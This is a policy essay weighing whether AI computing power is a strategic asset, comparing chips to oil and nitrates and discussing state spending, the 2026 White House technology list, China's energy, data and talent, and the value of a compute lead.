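Oil also has all three kinds of externality, and compute is often compared to it. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, who called compute the "high-octane fuel" that American forces must never run out of. Elly Rostoum, in an essay for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, wants governments to treat computing infrastructure as an asset comparable to energy reserves.

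Compute most resembles oil in what it does. Both are physical inputs to a huge range of civilian and military work, and both can make a country choose between performance and independence. Before the First World War, Winston Churchill had to decide whether to convert the Royal Navy to oil. Oil-fired ships were faster and had a longer range, but Britain had plenty of coal and would have to import its oil from far away. A government that relies on American models in American data centres gives up independence for performance in much the same way.

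Chips are less like oil in how they age. Oil in a reserve keeps most of its usefulness for years, while a stock of chips quickly loses value relative to the world's supply. The world's AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. At that rate, a country that held a tenth of it and bought no more chips would have about 3 per cent after a year and 1 per cent after two. Chips also wear out or become uneconomic. Epoch AI's cost model uses an annual capital cost of 24 per cent of the purchase price, which implies a life of about five years if financing costs 6 per cent.

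On the other hand, running a chip does not use it up, so a chip embargo works more slowly than an oil embargo. Japan depended on the United States for 80 per cent of its oil when Washington cut off the supply in 1941, and the embargo devastated its forces. A country that can no longer buy chips keeps the ones it has already installed but cannot add computing capacity, which may take a year or more to hurt.

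Chips are also manufactured, so a country can eventually learn to make them, whereas it cannot create an oil field. Nitrates are a better comparison than oil because German chemists found a way to make them synthetically. Without that process, Germany might have lost the First World War much earlier. For now, though, chips are harder to replace than oil. Späth notes that oil importers can spread their purchases among many sellers, while several layers of AI production have only one or two suppliers. Leverage over chips is therefore probably stronger than leverage over oil, but less permanent.

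Finally, people can use a chip in another country over a network, whereas oil has to be delivered. This makes an embargo on hardware easier to evade, but it also lets the chip's owner cut off the user at once. Rostoum thinks allocating hundreds of thousands of advanced chips is closer to negotiating military bases or nuclear cooperation than to ordinary export licensing. When Washington considered the UAE's request, officials discussed where the chips would be, who would run them and what the UAE would owe in return. For deals on that scale, the comparison with bases or nuclear cooperation fits better than the one with oil.

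### What the spending shows

Companies and governments behave as though compute matters. OpenAI's Stargate project is a $500 billion plan to reach 10 gigawatts by 2028, according to Späth. China's four largest internet companies have committed $84 billion to AI infrastructure by 2027. Japan has put more than $16 billion of public money into Rapidus, which hopes to make 2-nanometre chips, and the European Union has promised €20 billion for large AI data centres, though the programme has been delayed repeatedly.

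Long contracts are better evidence than announcements because a buyer who is wrong still has to pay. Anthropic's promise to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over a decade is one example. SK hynix's customers also had money at stake when they offered to pay for its new memory production lines.

All this supports only the first factor in Ding and Dafoe's formula, since heavy private spending shows that buyers think compute is important. It does not show that the market undersupplies compute, and if anything suggests the opposite. It also does not show who benefits when the chips are running.

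The buyers may also be wrong about what compute is worth. Rostoum says demand for AI computing has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, well ahead of gains in efficiency, and worries more about shortages than about a bubble. But a shortage means only that current orders exceed supply, which can also happen in a bubble. An asset can be both strategic and overpriced. American railways changed the economy, but railway speculation helped cause the crash of 1873. The tracks remained useful after their owners went bankrupt. After an AI crash, the grid connections and buildings would keep their value much better than the chips.

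Rivalry can raise spending too. In a standard economic model of a contest, each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If the prize is worth $100 billion, two equal competitors spend $25 billion each, or $50 billion together. Five spend $16 billion each, or $80 billion together. The extra $30 billion comes from the added competition, since the prize is still worth the same. Similarly, when governments announce AI programmes because their neighbours have done so, the spending may reflect rivalry rather than a more valuable prize.

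### Did the White House drop data centres?

Official lists of important technologies seem to answer the question more directly. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *White House cuts data centers, batteries, and AR* reported that the federal list of critical and emerging technologies had shrunk from 18 categories to 14 and no longer included data centres.

The report was accurate. The previous list, the National Science and Technology Council's *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2024), included cloud services and data centres under advanced computing. The new list, an appendix to the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), omits both. But it still covers most of what goes into a data centre's computing equipment: supercomputing for AI, specialised AI hardware, chip-design software, manufacturing equipment and advanced packaging. It cuts power technologies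 more heavily. Batteries, grid integration and gas turbines are gone, and nuclear energy is the only form of generation with its own category.

The list mainly guides federal research. Agencies are supposed to make American leadership in the listed areas a focus of their research and development. Tom's Hardware says agencies also consult the list when they write export controls, screen foreign investment and vet research proposals. The White House says the list doesn't cover everything important to national security and that its subfields are examples. In 2024 the National Science and Technology Council told readers not to treat its version as a ranking for policy or funding.

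The White House did not explain the deletion. One possible reason is that the same strategy tells agencies to spend research money where it complements private investment, and private investors are already paying for data centres. This would fit Ding and Dafoe's test, under which an important asset may need no extra government help. It would not fully explain the deletion, because gas turbines were also removed even though buyers wait about five years for a large one. The government remained interested in compute. The strategy calls export controls "a strategic instrument", and three months later the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of chips abroad.

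Such lists have a poor record. When Japan seemed to be overtaking the United States in the late 1980s, American officials and industry groups published dozens of them. Ding and Dafoe found that most had little theory behind them and that one official panel gave no criteria. Government analysts calculated a $17 billion "high-tech" trade deficit by counting whole industries, which included makers of scales and cash registers. When they counted only high-tech products, the deficit became a $3.5 billion surplus. Military planners also overlooked a rayon fibre used in missiles and rockets until November 1988, when its only producer, Avtex, announced that it was closing.

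### Energy, data and talent

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that compute gets too much attention, since an AI system is only as strong as its weakest input. The group points to electricity, data and engineers as other inputs, and thinks China may have the advantage in all three.

Its figures date from 2025 or earlier. China was on course to award 77,000 doctorates a year in science and engineering, compared with about 40,000 in the United States, and had 7 million software engineers to America's 4 million. American AI companies faced at least 47 copyright lawsuits over training data, while Chinese companies faced about five. China also has more than a billion internet users, though American platforms collect data from nearly every country.

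But if the weakest input sets the limit, a surplus of the others is worth little. Goujon and colleagues estimate that by 2030 China will have enough spare electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centres, more than twice the projected American figure. Huawei's system needs about 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing, which cuts the useful amount to the equivalent of about 110 gigawatts. That would still match the United States, so they conclude that China's problem is making the chips. Data seems to be similar. DeepSeek blamed its V3.2 model's narrower knowledge of the world on a lack of training compute, even though the company works under the looser data rules the group describes.

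The weakest-input argument therefore gives Washington good reason to worry about its own grid and immigration rules, but it does little to show that chips matter less to China.

Some data may be strategic in its own right. Web text is easy to copy, and Späth says developers have already used most of what is public. Owners of private records, however, can refuse access. Ukraine's defence ministry, for instance, lets more than 100 allied companies train AI on over two million hours of combat drone footage. Ukraine decides who gets the footage, and a rival cannot easily produce an equivalent.

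Späth makes a stronger claim for talent, calling it the most durable source of advantage. Competitors can't copy researchers through distillation, as they can models. By one estimate, fewer than 1,000 people can build and advance frontier models. They take about a decade to train, and companies have offered some of them contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

However, researchers can resign and move. Those trained in Europe often leave for American laboratories, mainly for the pay, and Americans for Responsible Innovation lists access to the best computing equipment among America's attractions. Part of the American lead in talent may therefore result from its lead in compute. Compute is also not enough without talent, and Musk's laboratory at one point had more chips than it could use. Talent and compute are hard to rank because each makes the other more valuable, and research on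 how far one can replace the other is inconclusive.

### Does the whole stack decide?

Goujon and colleagues think the usual focus on chips, cloud and models overstates the US position by leaving out the layers where China is strong. Their 0-to-4 scores, based on market shares, cover eight layers.

| Layer | United States | Its partners | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
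| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Connectivity | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The source gives no column totals, but they come to 13.9 for China and 10.5 for the United States, or 17.2 with its partners. These totals weight every layer equally, so assembling phones and drones counts as much as making advanced chips. Market share also doesn't show how hard a supplier would be to replace.

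Much of the disagreement is about the future. Goujon and colleagues accept that superior compute is helping American developers extend their lead at the frontier, but they expect more of the value in the 2030s to come from robots, vehicles and factories that use AI, for which China makes many of the magnets, batteries and devices. If they are right, compute will still be necessary but less decisive. If most of the value continues to come from large models in data centres, the narrower view will be more accurate.

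### Adoption

Others think that using AI well matters more than having the best model. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change how they work. Ding's 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, argues that the lasting winners of earlier industrial revolutions were the countries that spread new technology widely. He had already taken this view in his work with Dafoe. They thought AI's infrastructure effects were the most important and that dependence on hardware received disproportionate attention. They expected effective adoption to take decades if AI followed the pattern of electricity.

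Military history offers some support. Germany had better radar than Britain in the 1930s, but its navy did not share the work with the air force. Two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected a British bombing raid and no fighters went up to meet it. Britain got far more from its radar by building it into a working air-defence system.

ChatGPT is a more recent example. Developers had been able to use GPT-3 since 2020, but the public took little notice until OpenAI released a later version with a simple chat window in 2022. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. The underlying model had also improved, so the chat window doesn't fully explain the growth.

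The American campaign against Iran in 2026 suggests that an important use of AI may need little compute. Späth reports that the Pentagon's targeting system, Maven, processed up to 20 billion tokens a day. Fewer than 500 H100s running at a tenth of full speed could process that many with a model of the size Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4o. A larger model and uneven demand might raise the figure to several thousand, still a tiny part of the 1.2 million H100e that Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Most armed forces lack a system like the Pentagon's, which connected the model to its intelligence and its planners.

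A country needs a great deal of compute to spread AI agents through its economy. China wants AI agents, devices and applications to reach more than 70 per cent penetration of its economy by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, though the targets are vague. On Bahi's figures, a billion coding tasks a day, or ten each for 100 million workers, would take about six gigawatts, more than three times OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. Models that need less compute would lower this figure, but mass adoption would still require a large amount.

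### One race or two

Späth, whose paper was part of a project with Austria's defence ministry, thinks most governments are pursuing the wrong goal. The United States and China are competing for first place, and for them compute is decisive. Other countries cannot come first or control the whole supply chain, but they can get most of what they want from open models, which catch up with the frontier in three to six months. The choice they face is whom to depend on and on what terms.

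This fits Ding and Dafoe's point that whether an asset is strategic depends on what a state is trying to do. It is sensible advice for a country like Austria, with two reservations that Späth also makes. Open models may stop catching up if developers find a way to prevent distillation, and more capable agents will need more compute to run.

The argument is less convincing about the two leaders. If a delay of a few months hardly matters to Austria, it is not obvious why the same delay should cause a compounding loss for China. It might if the leader's AI speeds up its own research, or if a brief advantage in cyber-attack or defence can decide a conflict. Both are possible, but followers in a winner-take-all race do not usually catch up within months.

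### What a lead is worth

Ben Buchanan, who did as much as anyone to put compute at the centre of American policy, now makes a more limited claim for it. In a late 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he said the best defence of the policy is that a lead in computing power "buys us time", and that the United States gets "zero points" if it wastes that time. The interviewers summarised his view as saying that the lead buys time, not safety.

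Buchanan sees three competitions with China: to build the best models, to spread them around the world, and to put them to use in national security. Compute helps most with the first. He fears that the United States could win the first and still lose the third, as happened with the tank, which Britain and France invented in the First World War but Germany worked out how to use in the Second. Buchanan advises Anthropic and other AI companies, so he has some interest in governments adopting their products. But he is also admitting the limits of a policy he helped write.

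At recent rates of progress, using ten times as much training compute may give a lead of only about eight to eleven months. In the 1980s the Pentagon's weapons used about 400 programming languages and variants, and when officials tried to agree on a standard with defence contractors, the Air Force did not send anyone to the meeting.
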